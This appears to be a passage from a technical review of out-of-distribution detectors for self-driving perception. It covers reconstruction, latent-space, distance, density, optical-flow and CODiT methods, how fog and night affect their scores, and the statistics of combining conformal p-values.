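Cai and Koutsoukos's results suggest that the extra draws helped little. Going from 5 to 20 reconstructions quadrupled the running time but shortened the delay by only about one frame. Even after the p-values were combined, the values for in-distribution and OOD frames overlapped by about 32%, which they acknowledge would cause many false alarms if the detector used the values directly. Most of the reduction in false alarms came from CUSUM, which ignores a brief spike at a road sign and responds to a run of high values.

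The detector in their 2022 paper is also designed to keep irrelevant details from raising the score. A *saliency map* estimates how much each pixel influences the driving network's output, and the detector multiplies each pixel's squared error by that influence before adding the errors up. A badly drawn tree then counts for less than a badly drawn car ahead. Computing the map takes 1.4 to 4.4 milliseconds, depending on the algorithm.

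In the braking test, this lengthened the VAE's delay to between 21 and 24 frames. Cai and Koutsoukos consider the longer delay reasonable because the distance error is still very small just after the rain passes 20. False alarms over the same six settings barely changed, falling from four to three for the VAE and rising from four to five for SVDD. The method also depends on the driving network for its map. In thick fog, that network may well rely on the wrong part of the image, and the map would then direct the detector there too.

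### Why fog can lower the score

Rain adds streaks and reflections that a decoder trained on dry roads has trouble reproducing. Fog mostly takes detail away. A simple model of fog blends each pixel of the clear scene with a uniform grey:

foggy pixel = t × clear pixel + (1 − t) × grey

Here t is the share of light that gets through. A VAE usually blurs fine detail such as leaves, railings and lettering, which causes much of its error. When t is 0.5, fog halves the contrast of this detail, and the squared error from blurring it falls to a quarter. A frame that scored 40 in clear weather would then score 10, plus the decoder's error in reproducing the grey haze. The foggy frame would score higher than the clear one only if the haze error exceeded 30.

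Uniform grey is easy to reproduce, so the haze error may well be smaller than that. If so, the foggy frame gets a *high* p-value and the detector treats it as exceptionally normal. Two of the detectors that Kaur and colleagues compared missed nearly all the simulated fog, perhaps for a similar reason.

Darkness can also lower a VAE's anomaly score. If a night scene is a tenth as bright as the same scene by day, the same relative reconstruction error gives a hundredth of the squared error. Camera noise, headlight glare and wet reflections raise the score, so the result at night depends on which effect is larger. A VAE's success with rain is therefore weak evidence that it will detect fog or night.

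An engineer can partly fix this by raising an alarm on unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones. Keeping the overall false-alarm rate at 5% then means allowing 2.5% at each end, which raises the smallest usable calibration set from 19 to 39 windows. This helps when fog pushes the score well below its normal range, but fails when the lost detail lowers the score about as much as the badly drawn haze raises it.

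### Scoring the latent variables

The decoder is unnecessary if the latent variables already register the weather. Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems*, use a VAE whose training puts extra weight, β, on keeping the latent distributions near the standard normal. The extra pressure is meant to make different variables respond to different features of the scene, such as rain or brightness. For each variable, the score measures the gap between the encoder's distribution and the standard normal with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

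score = ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation that the encoder gives for the frame. With μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.5 the score is about 0.44, and if heavy rain pushes μ to 3 it rises to about 4.8. The detector averages this over a few selected variables.

Ramakrishna and colleagues selected these variables by grouping their training scenes into two sets, one in which mainly the rain varies and one in which mainly the brightness varies. They kept the variables whose divergence varied most across the scenes of each set, which left five out of 30. The variable most sensitive to rain also indicates that rain is the cause, and another does the same for brightness. Knowing the cause could help the car respond, for instance by switching from the camera to radar or lidar in heavy rain.

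They tested the detector in CARLA, with 4,000 training and 2,000 calibration images. They treated rain settings up to 50 as in-distribution, although Cai and Koutsoukos had counted anything above 20 in the same simulator as OOD. At a rain setting of 60, the steering network's predictions went wrong and the car hit a side wall. In the test scenes, the rain jumped from 40 to 60, or the brightness from 25 to 60, two seconds into the drive.

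The detector reached an F1 score of 97%. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of OOD frames that the detector flags. Choosing the variables mattered more for this figure than raising β. A plain VAE, with β = 1, scored 86% when it used all 30 variables and 96% when it used five. Raising β to 1.4 added only about one point, but it did improve the result for the feature that the detector handled worst, from 63% to 96%. (The paper's formulas for precision and recall are swapped. F1 comes out the same either way, but the 96% may really be a precision where the text describes a recall.)

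The evidence that the variables separate rain from brightness is weaker. Ramakrishna and colleagues measured separation with the mutual information gap, which compares how much information the two most informative variables carry about a feature. The gap would be 1 if one variable carried all the information and the next carried none. Their best network scored 0.0018. The variable chosen to indicate rain also varied with brightness nearly as much as it did with rain. In the runs they plot, each indicator crossed its threshold only for its own feature, but the weather in the test scenes changed abruptly while most other things stayed constant. On a road missing from the training data, the method had a reported precision of only 46% at recognising that neither rain nor brightness was the cause. Detectors dedicated to rain or brightness scored roughly 1% because they raised alarms on that road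 anyway.

On one processor core, the detector took 74 milliseconds per frame, just under the 77 available at 13 frames a second. Deep SVDD took 41 milliseconds and VAE reconstruction took 53. Using all 30 latent variables took about 400 milliseconds. This is odd because the encoder runs once in either case and the formula needs only a few operations per variable, so the difference is probably due to the code. The average detection delay was 12.6 frames, or nearly a second, during which the simulated car travelled about 50 centimetres at half a metre a second.

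The latent score can also miss unfamiliar frames. It measures distance from the standard normal, so a frame gets the lowest possible score, zero, when the encoder returns μ = 0 and σ = 1. An encoder tends to return values like these when the image contains little information. Very thick fog could therefore look normal by this score too, even though it doesn't involve reconstructing the image.

### Comparing with stored examples

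A *memory bank* stores a selection of training frames and scores a new frame by its distance from the nearest one. To build the bank, an algorithm picks frames until every training frame lies within a chosen distance of a stored frame, then swaps frames to reduce the average distance. Because the stored frames are actual photographs, an engineer can see how the nearest match differs from the new frame and, if the difference is a cyclist, for example, collect more recordings of cyclists.

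Squared pixel differences are a bad distance for this purpose, because moving the camera by a few pixels changes almost all of them. The *structural similarity index* (SSIM) instead compares small patches of two images:

SSIM = (2m₁m₂ + c₁)(2s₁₂ + c₂) / [(m₁² + m₂² + c₁)(s₁² + s₂² + c₂)]

Here m is a patch's average brightness, s² is the variance of its pixel values, and s₁₂ is the covariance between the two patches. The small constants c₁ and c₂ keep the fraction stable in dark or flat areas. Two identical patches score 1.

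Fog lowers this similarity. Suppose a stored frame shows the same street in clear weather, and fog cuts the contrast to a fraction k without changing the pattern. Without the constants, the variance factor becomes 2k/(1 + k²), which is 0.8 when the contrast halves and 0.38 when it drops to a fifth. A foggy frame is therefore further from its clear counterpart, even though it would be easier for a VAE to rebuild. The effect will be weaker on a street with no close match in the bank, because the patches there don't line up even in clear weather.

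The computation needed grows with the number of stored frames. If the distance obeys the triangle inequality (a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route), the detector can skip many comparisons. For example, if the new frame is 2 units from stored frame A, and stored frame B is 10 units from A, the new frame must be at least 8 units from B, so B can't be the nearest match. SSIM needs a small modification to satisfy the triangle inequality.

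With a suitable distance function, the memory bank can hold lidar scans instead of camera images. Fog and spray appear in these scans as stray reflections close to the car. The method can also test a window of frames without assuming they are independent, by taking the harmonic mean of their p-values. For three p-values of 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.1, while Fisher's method, which assumes independence, gives 0.032. With the harmonic mean, the alarm threshold must be somewhat below ε to keep the false-alarm rate at ε.

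### Distance and density in a network's features

A cheaper option is to compare features, the few hundred or few thousand numbers that a network computes inside itself on the way to its output. The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far a feature vector f lies from the training average m, taking into account how much each feature normally varies:

distance² = (f − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f − m)

S is the covariance matrix of the training features. Suppose two features are uncorrelated, and their standard deviations are 10 and 0.5. A deviation of 5 adds 0.25 to the squared distance in the first feature and 100 in the second. A small change in a feature that hardly varies in ordinary driving can therefore raise an alarm.

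A single average describes the training data badly if they fall into separate clusters, such as day and dusk, because the midpoint between the clusters would look more normal than either cluster. Nearest-neighbour distance avoids this by comparing the new vector with individual training vectors. This is far too slow on raw pixels. In Cai and Koutsoukos's 2022 paper, comparing one frame with all 8,160 training images took about two seconds and required 1.2 billion pixel differences. Using 512 features per image instead reduces this to about four million differences.

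Using features from the driving network takes almost no extra computation, but those features may not contain information about the weather. A network that estimates distance well in drizzle has learned to produce much the same features with and without drizzle, so a detector that uses them will not flag it. This is desirable while the network's estimates are accurate, but the features may also lack information about the weather when the estimates become unreliable. Layers near the input generally keep more information about brightness and contrast than layers near the output, so the choice of layer affects which weather the detector can recognise.

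Density-based detectors estimate how probable the frame or its features are, and treat improbable ones as unfamiliar. *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image* lists Gaussian mixtures, kernel density estimates and normalizing flows (networks that compute a likelihood directly) among the models used for this. Unfamiliar images can still receive high likelihoods. Deep generative models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles have given higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to photographs of the kind they were trained on.

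Part of the explanation is geometric. For 1,000 independent variables, each with a standard normal distribution, the density is highest where all of them are zero. The log density there is about 500 higher than at a typical sample. But samples practically never come near that point, because the squares of their values add up to about 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. Halving every value in a typical sample, roughly as fog pulls pixels towards a uniform grey, reduces the sum of squares to about 250 and raises the log density by about 375. The result is plainly abnormal, but it has a higher density than any sample the distribution will realistically produce.

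Image likelihoods also depend heavily on smoothness, because a model can predict each pixel of a smooth image from its neighbours. Fog smooths images, so it can raise their likelihood. One remedy is the same two-sided test as for reconstruction error, which flags both unusually high and unusually low likelihoods. Another is a likelihood ratio, which divides the likelihood by that of a second model that captures only general properties such as smoothness. The ratio removes the advantage that smooth images have, but it could also remove the evidence of fog if loss of texture is the main change.

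Applying the density model to a network's features instead of raw pixels reduces these problems but doesn't eliminate them. On simulated and real driving images with artificially added weather, distance-based detectors performed best overall and most consistently. Density-based detectors were close behind, and reconstruction-based detectors varied more between conditions. This ordering fits the braking experiment, where distance from the SVDD centre gave shorter delays than VAE reconstruction with a fraction of the computation.

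### Real roads

Results from simulated rain may not carry over to real cameras. Cai and Koutsoukos (2022) also used recordings that Ford made with its test vehicles across the seasons. The driving network estimated changes in the car's heading from camera images at seven frames a second. They trained this network and the detectors on one cloudy drive along freeways, overpasses and bridges. The OOD recordings came from a sunny drive through residential streets.

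In 50 in-distribution and 50 OOD episodes of 20 seconds each, no setting produced a false alarm, and none missed more than one OOD episode. Average delays ranged from 10 to 16 frames, or about 1.4 to 2.3 seconds. However, the weather and the type of road changed together, so a detector that responded to houses and parked cars but not to sunlight would have achieved the same result.

A new drive could also look unfamiliar to the detector whatever the weather, because the calibration scores are probably too low. Cai and Koutsoukos shuffled the 4,445 frames of the cloudy drive and put one in five into the calibration set. If the frames were consecutive, about 96% of the calibration frames had at least one immediate neighbour, a seventh of a second away, in the training set, so the networks had in effect already trained on those scenes.

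Ramakrishna and colleagues ran a smaller test on nuImages, a collection of real driving photographs, and their detector flagged 65 of 70 OOD images. These images were OOD because they showed traffic or pedestrians but not both, while the training scenes had both. All the test scenes were sunny. To test whether a detector recognises unfamiliar weather on real roads, researchers would need recordings of the same route in clear and bad weather, plus a second clear drive to check that the detector does not flag images when only the date has changed.

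## How do detectors recognise abnormal motion in camera video?

The VAE detectors in the previous section score each frame separately and then combine the scores. They cannot detect a skid if each of its frames looks ordinary, because the scores contain no information about how one frame relates to the next.

A frozen camera exposes the same weakness. If the camera sticks on an ordinary stretch of road, the detector computes the same normal score for every frame and never raises an alarm. If it sticks on a speed-limit sign that the VAE reconstructs badly, the running sum climbs and the alarm soon goes off. The outcome depends only on which image the camera stuck on. Kaur and colleagues froze 27 simulated drives at random points and found that both the reconstruction VAE and the β-VAE did poorly.

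A driving network that takes in several frames still needs a monitor. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) compared driving models in unfamiliar conditions. A vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and relates them to one another, averaged 57.2% accuracy with a single frame, while a multi-frame version with the same running time averaged 49.2%.

### Measuring movement with optical flow

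*Optical flow* is the apparent movement of each pixel from one frame to the next. Algorithms estimate it by assuming that a point in the scene keeps its brightness as it moves. For small movements this gives

Iₓu + Iᵧv + Iₜ = 0

where Iₓ and Iᵧ are the changes in brightness from one pixel to the next, horizontally and vertically, Iₜ is the change at a fixed pixel between the two frames, and u and v are the unknown movements. Suppose brightness rises by 10 for each pixel to the right and doesn't vary vertically. If a pixel darkens by 20 between frames, the pattern has moved two pixels to the right. The vertical movement drops out of the equation, so algorithms also have to use neighbouring pixels and assume that they move together.

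When a car drives straight ahead, the flow points outwards from the spot the car is moving towards. In the picture, nearby road moves fast and distant hills barely move. In a skid, that spot shifts sideways. If the camera covers 90 degrees across 160 pixels and the car points 25 degrees away from its direction of travel, the spot lies 37 pixels from the middle of the picture, once the flow caused by the car's rotation is subtracted.

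Feng, Ng and Easwaran built a detector on this idea in *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications* (2021). The detector shrinks the frames to 120 by 160 pixels and computes six flow fields from seven consecutive frames. One encoder compresses the horizontal movements to 12 latent variables, and another does the same for the vertical movements. The decoder is needed only for training. As in the β-VAE detector, the score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a standard normal distribution, here summed over all 24 variables.

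The detector was trained on 27,519 frames from Synthia, a collection of simulated driving videos, all showing dry daytime driving on straight roads. The abnormal episodes included a car or pedestrian suddenly appearing in the lane, a crash ahead, a rapidly closing gap and a car that shook up and down. Turns at junctions are normal driving, but they also counted as out-of-distribution, only because the training videos had none.

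The flow detector's AUROC was between 98.0% and 99.2% on abnormal motion and rain. AUROC is the probability that a random OOD window scores as stranger than a random in-distribution one, so guessing would score 50%. The best results for the two image-based VAE detectors were 79% and 81%. But when Feng and colleagues set the threshold to catch 95% of the abnormal-motion windows, only 48% of the flow detector's alarms were correct. Abnormal motion is much rarer on real roads than in this test, so an even smaller share of alarms would be correct there.

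Precision rose to 83% after they changed the distribution with which the detector compares its latent variables. Flow values in ordinary driving cluster tightly around zero, so they replaced the standard normal's variance of 1 with 0.01 for horizontal and 0.005 for vertical movement. Training with the Kullback–Leibler divergence is unstable for such narrow distributions. They used the squared Wasserstein distance instead, which for each variable is

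(μ − m)² + (σ − s)²

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation from the encoder, and m and s are those of the reference distribution.

Using more frames also improved precision. Feng and colleagues trained two versions on real driving videos from nuScenes and tested them on Synthia's abnormal motion. Precision was 37% with one flow field and 79% with six. At 50 km/h and 25 frames a second, one flow field covers about half a metre of travel and six cover 3.3 metres.

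### What optical flow leaves out

Flow contains little information about a scene's appearance, which helps a detector work in new places. When Feng and colleagues trained their detector on one collection and tested it on the other, its AUROC fell by at most 6.4 percentage points. The image-based detectors scored around 50% or lower in six of eight such tests.

If fog or darkness reduces all brightness differences by the same factor, Iₓ, Iᵧ and Iₜ in the flow equation shrink together and the solution for u and v doesn't change. A flow detector can therefore recognise a crash in moderate fog but has little information about the fog itself. Rain is easier to detect because falling drops add movement, mostly vertical. Using only the vertical half of the score raised the AUROC for rain added to nuScenes videos from 84% to 88%.

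When visibility is close to zero, flow becomes unreliable too. For this case, Feng and colleagues propose a second detector, which multiplies a VAE's reconstruction error by the ratio of the training images' average entropy to the new frame's entropy. Fog lowers the frame's entropy, so the multiplier raises the score. Their printed formula takes the smaller of this ratio and 1, which would cancel the correction, but their text describes taking the larger. The F1 score for fog rose from 76% to 86% on nuScenes but didn't improve on Synthia. The multiplier is probably too weak for heavy fog. Halving the contrast can cut the squared error to a quarter, and the entropy would have to fall from an average of 5.4 to about 1.3 to compensate.

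A frozen camera is hard for a flow detector to recognise because the flow is zero everywhere, as it is when a car waits in still traffic, and the Synthia training videos included stops at junctions. Only a window that includes the start of the freeze shows impossible motion, because the car appears to go from full speed to a standstill between two frames.

Optical flow is also limited to images, because solving its equation requires neighbouring pixels, which a wheel-speed reading doesn't have. Feng and colleagues' score has no bound on false alarms either, although engineers could add one by ranking each score among calibration scores.

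A detector can also measure change between frames with learned features. *What Matters in Autonomous Driving Anomaly Detection* (2024) notes that CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, produces features for each frame separately and so ignores motion. The paper adds a second set of features by shifting the sequence in time, which shows how each frame differs from its neighbours. It also keeps the original features, because motion alone may not be enough to identify an abnormal event.

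### Predicting how a window was altered

CODiT, which Kaur and colleagues released in 2022 and presented at a conference in 2023, changes the order or speed of a window of frames and tests whether a network can identify the change, without computing flow. The five options are to leave the window alone, double its speed by skipping every second frame, shuffle the frames, reverse them, or reverse only the second half.

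To train the network, engineers take a 16-frame window of ordinary driving, apply one option at random, and adjust the network so that it gives a high probability to the correct one. The network's filters span several frames as well as neighbouring pixels, so it can use movement. The non-conformity score is the cross-entropy loss:

score = −ln q

where q is the probability that the network gave to the option actually applied. The score is 0.11 when q is 0.9, 1.61 when q is 0.2 (an even guess among five) and 4.6 when q is 0.01.

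Engineers take one random window from each of the 13 calibration drives, apply a random option to each window and store the 13 scores as a calibration set. They do this 20 times. On the road, the detector applies a random option to the new window, scores the result and computes a p-value from the first calibration set. It repeats this with the other 19 sets, combines the 20 p-values with Fisher's method and raises an alarm if the result is below ε.

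A network trained on normal driving should do worse on abnormal motion because the cues it learned may no longer apply. In ordinary forward driving, lampposts grow and drift towards the edges of the picture. When the video is played backwards, they shrink towards the middle. These cues separate the options in the training videos, but training doesn't ensure that they work when a car slides sideways. Kaur and colleagues found that the network's average loss was higher on skidding cars than on normal driving for all five options.

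If the camera freezes, the network cannot identify which option was applied, because sixteen copies of one image make the same clip under every option. It therefore returns the same five probabilities each time, and −ln q averaged over the options is at least ln 5, or 1.61, however good the network is. Unfortunately, the same is true when the car is waiting in completely still traffic. A simpler program that checks for identical frames would probably be enough to detect a camera that repeats an image exactly, since sensor noise makes even two pictures of a motionless scene differ slightly.

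Repeating the test matters because an abnormal window can pass one version of it. For example, if traffic is moving at twice the normal speed and CODiT leaves the window unchanged, the network will probably predict "double speed", which is wrong, and the score will be high. If CODiT doubles the speed again, the network may still predict "double speed", which is now correct, and the score will be low. About four of 20 random draws leave the window unchanged.

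The method can still miss abnormal motion if its order and speed are easy to recognise. For example, a car ahead that brakes hard for no reason may be dangerous, but a network could still easily tell whether the clip is running backwards.

*iDECODe* (Kaur, Jha and colleagues, 2022) used a similar idea for individual images and audio recordings. CODiT extends it to the order of data in a window.

### Weather, frozen cameras and skids

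For the weather tests, Kaur and colleagues used software to add gradually increasing fog, snow or darkness to 27 simulated clear-weather drives. In the table, "caught" means the share of OOD windows flagged at a threshold that leaves 90% of clear-weather windows unflagged.

| Detector | Fog: AUROC | Fog: caught | Snow: AUROC | Snow: caught | Night: AUROC | Night: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
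| VAE | 52.0% | 2.3% | 53.2% | 0% | 50.9% | 1.8% |
| β-VAE | 41.0% | 2.8% | 97.5% | 99.7% | 95.6% | 71.9% |
| Optical flow | 86.1% | 28.0% | 95.9% | 78.2% | 75.1% | 0.4% |
| CODiT | 99.7% | 98.1% | 96.7% | 86.5% | 98.9% | 94.6% |

CODiT did best on fog and night. The β-VAE's AUROC on fog was below 50%, so it usually scored foggy windows as more normal than clear ones. CODiT probably detects fog well because fog hides the texture that its network needs to identify order and speed. On snow, the β-VAE's AUROC was less than one point higher than CODiT's, but it missed only 0.3% of snowy windows at this threshold, while CODiT missed 13.5%.

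The synthetic weather may have favoured detectors that look at motion, because the software that added it is designed to alter single road images. If it placed the fog or snowflakes afresh in each frame, they would have flickered, unlike real weather. Flicker could explain why CODiT flagged fog and snow with an average delay of zero windows, even though the weather was supposed to build up gradually. A test on video of real fog would show whether detection depends on flicker.

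CODiT also outperformed the optical-flow detector on the frozen-camera drives and on real videos of skidding cars. The skid dataset has 72 clips of cars driving straight and 100 of cars drifting. Kaur and colleagues split the straight-driving clips into 24 for training, 14 for calibration and 34 for testing.

On these clips, they also varied the number of options the network had to tell apart, using five p-values per window. The AUROC was between 84.8% and 87.7% with three options, depending on which three they used, between 88.1% and 89.6% with four, and 90.8% with all five. The best set of three and the best set of four both left out shuffling. A shuffled clip jumps about so much that a network can probably recognise it even during a skid, which would make that option less informative.

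An AUROC of 91% is respectable for real video, but all the normal clips show cars driving straight, so a detector that raised an alarm whenever a car turned might have done just as well. To show that CODiT recognises a loss of grip, researchers would need to train it on ordinary bends and lane changes too, and test it on skids in similar bends.

Kaur and colleagues also tested CODiT on walking patterns recorded by force sensors, where optical flow cannot be computed. They replaced the changes of order with filters that keep only the fast or slow part of the signal. Healthy people were in-distribution, and patients with one of three neurodegenerative diseases were OOD. With windows of 16 readings, CODiT's overall AUROC was 84%, against 76% for a simpler baseline. For amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, the baseline scored higher at this length (78% against 69%), but CODiT scored higher with longer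 windows. The comparison includes only five healthy test subjects, so one person with an unusual walk could change these figures noticeably.

CODiT takes about 3 milliseconds for each p-value, or 60 milliseconds for 20 computed one after another, which is fast enough for ten frames a second. The flow detector took 7.6 milliseconds on a workstation, or 26.3 when it couldn't reuse earlier flow fields. It took about half a second on a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer. Kaur and colleagues compared CODiT only with detectors from 2020 and 2021, so it is unclear whether detectors from 2025 or 2026 that score whole windows would beat it on the same videos.

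### Twenty p-values from one window

To prove that CODiT keeps the conformal bound on false alarms, Kaur and colleagues treat the 20 p-values as independent, although they all come from the same 16 frames. The detector's random draws make the p-values independent only once the window and calibration drives are fixed. Across many ordinary windows, they are positively correlated.

Suppose the network does badly on one ordinary window in 20, whichever option the detector applies, and the calibration sets contain such windows at the same rate. When the car encounters one, most of its p-values will be 1/14 or 2/14, and Fisher's method will typically combine 20 of them into a value near 0.00001. A test at ε = 0.001 would flag nearly all these windows, so its false-alarm rate would be about 5%, or 50 times the nominal 0.1%. At ε = 0.05, the same detector's false-alarm rate would be only slightly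 above the nominal 5%.

More draws make this worse. If n p-values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, the sum of −ln p has variance n. If each pair of terms has correlation r, the variance is

n × [1 + (n − 1)r]

With n = 20 and r = 0.1, the variance is 58 instead of 20. Large sums, which trigger the alarm, are then much more common than Fisher's method assumes.

A small calibration set has the opposite effect. For independent, evenly spread p-values, −ln p averages 1. With 13 calibration windows, p can't fall below 1/14 and the average drops to 0.84, so the sum tends to be too low. This probably explains why CODiT had far fewer false alarms than the bound allows when Kaur and colleagues calibrated it with 14 windows from the skid collection. In their check with about 862 windows, described earlier, the dependence seems to have done little harm, but they used only five p-values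 per window instead of 20.

Engineers can restore the guarantee by averaging the 20 losses for each window and using the average as a single non-conformity score. They then take one window from each calibration drive, average its losses in the same way and rank the new window among them. Dependence among the 20 losses does not affect the guarantee, because the ranking compares whole windows. But with 13 drives, the smallest possible p-value is again 1/14, which is too high for a test at 0.05. CODiT gets below 1/14 only by counting repeated tests of one window as independent evidence.

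Another option is a merging rule that is valid however the p-values depend on each other. *Combining p-values via averaging* (2012) gives one that multiplies their geometric mean by e, about 2.72. With 13 calibration windows, the merged p-value can't fall below 2.72/14, or 0.19. The detector would need at least 54 calibration drives to raise an alarm at the 0.05 level. *Principled OOD Detection via Multiple Testing* also combines several conformal p-values for one input, using a multiple-testing procedure, and provides a guarantee on false alarms.

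### Long drives

CODiT checks 16 frames at a time, but a drive contains thousands of overlapping 16-frame windows. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Dependent Data for Cyber-physical Systems with Conformal Guarantees* (2024) extends CODiT to recordings of any length. The method slides the window along the recording, computes a Fisher value for each window, merges these values into one and compares the result with a threshold. Neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 frames, so merging the values with Fisher's method would count the same evidence many times. The paper instead tests four other merging functions: the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means, and the Bonferroni method, which uses only the lowest value.

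Each function needs a multiplier to remain valid however the values depend on one another. The multiplier is 2 for the arithmetic mean and e for the geometric mean. For the harmonic mean of K values it is 2 ln K, provided K is at least 10. Bonferroni multiplies the lowest value by K.

The choice affects which shifts the detector can find. The table shows two invented recordings of 100 windows each. The first represents a short skid, with a value of 0.000001 in 10 windows and 0.5 in the other 90. The second represents a mild but lasting change, with a value of 0.01 in all 100 windows.

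| Merging function | Short skid | Lasting change |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean × 2 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Geometric mean × e | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Harmonic mean × 2 ln K | 0.00009 | 0.09 |
| Bonferroni | 0.0001 | 1 |

At a threshold of 0.05, the arithmetic and geometric means miss the skid, while the harmonic mean and Bonferroni miss the lasting change. *Combining p-values via averaging* recommends the arithmetic or geometric mean when the tests are very similar, and Bonferroni when they are almost independent. Driving video has both kinds of tests, since neighbouring windows are nearly identical and windows ten minutes apart have little in common.

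The protection against dependence also makes the detector less sensitive when a recording's windows are nearly identical. *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (2020) points out that the average of identical p-values is that same value, so exact copies would need no multiplier. With the geometric mean, the merged value for near-identical windows is therefore up to 2.72 times higher than necessary.

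The 2024 paper gives a bound on the probability of a false alarm over the whole recording. This is much more useful than a bound for each window, but it holds only if each window's Fisher value is a valid p-value. Merging rules that allow for dependence between windows can't correct for dependence among the 20 p-values within a window. In the earlier example, one ordinary window in 20 had a Fisher value near 0.00001. A recording of 1,000 windows, which lasts about 100 seconds, would contain around 50 such windows. A single one is enough to lower the Bonferroni result to 0.01 and trigger a false alarm.

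The bound also applies to one test of a complete recording. If a car repeats the test after every new frame, each test can raise a false alarm, and the probability of at least one during the drive can exceed ε. Engineers could instead test fixed blocks of, for example, one minute and divide ε among them. But the detector could then report a skid up to a minute late, so any emergency response would still have to be triggered by CODiT's result for each window.

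## How do detectors recognise unusual movement by other road users?

Perception software already records the positions of each car, cyclist and pedestrian over time as a track, and a detector can look for unusual movement in these tracks without processing any pixels. Tracks contain no colour or texture, so rain and fog affect them only through tracking errors and changes in how people drive.

A *trajectory predictor* estimates where each road user will be in the next few seconds. Its encoder takes a road user's recent positions, the nearby traffic and a map of the lanes, and condenses them into a list of numbers called features. Its decoder turns the features into several possible futures with a probability for each, such as 70% for driving straight on and 30% for turning right. It also gives each future position a spread, which is larger when the prediction is less certain.

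*Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction* (Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) tests several detectors on Shifts, a collection of recorded traffic. The predictor receives the first five seconds of each ten-second scene and has to predict the other five. The 388,406 training scenes come from dry days in Moscow. Of the 36,804 test scenes, 9,939 count as OOD because they come from rain or snow, or from other cities such as Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv.

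### Four ways to score a scene

Reconstruction error works much as it does for images, except that the autoencoder rebuilds a track and the score is the distance between the original and rebuilt tracks. This distance depends on how complicated the track is. An ordinary three-point turn can therefore wrongly score as more unusual than a car travelling steadily the wrong way up a motorway, because the turn is harder to rebuild than the car's simple, smooth track.

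A one-class method draws a boundary around the features of ordinary scenes and scores a new scene by how far it falls outside that boundary. Deep SVDD, described earlier for camera images, is one such method. The *one-class support vector machine* is an older one that fits a flexible boundary around most of the training examples.

Wiederer and colleagues' own detector estimates density. Their encoder describes each road user with 128 features, which also reflect the traffic and lanes within 50 metres. They fit a Gaussian mixture, a sum of several bell-shaped clusters, to the features h of the training scenes. The score is

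score = −ln [φ₁N(h; μ₁, S₁) + … + φ₆N(h; μ₆, S₆)]

where N is the density of a cluster with centre μ and covariance S, and φ is the cluster's share of the mixture. A scene far from all six clusters has a low density and therefore a high score. The calculation takes 0.05 milliseconds per scene because the predictor has already computed the features.

An *ensemble* is several predictors trained separately for the same task. They should agree in familiar traffic and disagree in unfamiliar traffic, where the training data did not determine their answers. Some planners use this disagreement directly when choosing a path. An ensemble of five needs about five times as much computation as one predictor, though running them in parallel takes less time than running them in turn.

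On the Shifts dataset, the mixture model reached an AUROC of 56.8%. Two five-predictor ensembles scored 52.1% and 50.9%, slightly below single predictors of the same types (52.8% and 51.8%).

The mixture model's lead is small. If the scores of in-distribution and OOD scenes followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 56.8% would catch about 8% of OOD scenes at a false-alarm rate of 5%, compared with 5% for a detector with random scores. Wiederer and colleagues also chose the number of clusters by AUROC on a validation set with labelled OOD scenes, which a manufacturer facing unknown conditions would not have.

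The same kind of detector did better in tests by Guo and Su (2026), who used it as a baseline for their own method, which monitors prediction errors over time, in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*. The baseline's AUROC was 74% on highway traffic, 69% on mixed urban traffic and 62% on dense, unstructured urban traffic.

### What a near-chance ensemble means

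The better ensemble's uncertainty hardly separated dry-weather Moscow scenes from the OOD scenes, with an AUROC of 51%, but it was quite good at identifying scenes that the ensemble would predict badly. Wiederer and colleagues tested this for each score by discarding scenes in order, starting with the highest score, and measuring how quickly the average error of the remaining scenes fell. The better ensemble's result was 0.258, where lower is better and discarding scenes at random would give about 0.54.

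This is probably because the difficulty of prediction varies far more within a city than between cities. A car approaching a busy junction in Moscow could plausibly do several things, so its path is hard to predict, while a car following a straight road in Tel Aviv is easy to predict even if no predictor has trained on that city. The same ensemble's average error was 1.03 metres on in-distribution scenes and 1.30 metres on OOD scenes. This 26% increase matters for safety, but differences between individual scenes could easily hide it.

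Ensembles can also fail because their members make the same error. Five predictors trained on the same dry streets may all predict that a car will stop in the distance it needs on dry asphalt, even when the road isn't dry. This may have contributed to the result on Shifts, but it can't fully explain it, since the ensemble's uncertainty did identify many of the large errors.

By contrast, the mixture model was the best at recognising OOD scenes but poor at finding errors when Wiederer and colleagues tested it with their own predictor. It scored 0.440 for finding errors, where on this predictor a perfect order would score 0.190 and a random order 0.536. A small network trained to estimate the prediction error scored 0.232, but its AUROC for OOD scenes was only 52.3%. Wiederer and colleagues therefore recommend running both the mixture model and the network.

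The labels in Shifts also limit what any motion detector can achieve. They describe the city and the weather, so a parked car in Ann Arbor counts as OOD although it behaves the same as one in Moscow. A detector could identify such a scene from the lane map, but it would then be recognising the road layout, not unusual movement. Separate results for new cities and for bad weather would show how much each contributes.

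### Forecasting the past

The most direct way to test a prediction is to wait and compare it with what happens. On Shifts, a complete comparison would take five seconds. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) avoids the wait by making the network predict something that has already happened.

The method freezes the encoder of a trained trajectory predictor, so the predictions that the car uses do not change. It then splits the observed track in two. On the Shifts dataset, a track covers five seconds at five positions a second, so the 25 positions are split into the first 12 and the last 13. A new decoder is trained to forecast the second part from the encoder's features for the first.

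The encoder takes 25 positions, so the method stretches the first part of each track to that length by adding points on straight lines between the recorded ones. It also stretches the second part to match the length of the decoder's forecasts. The closer spacing of the points makes every car appear to move at less than half its real speed, but the new decoder trains on tracks stretched in the same way.

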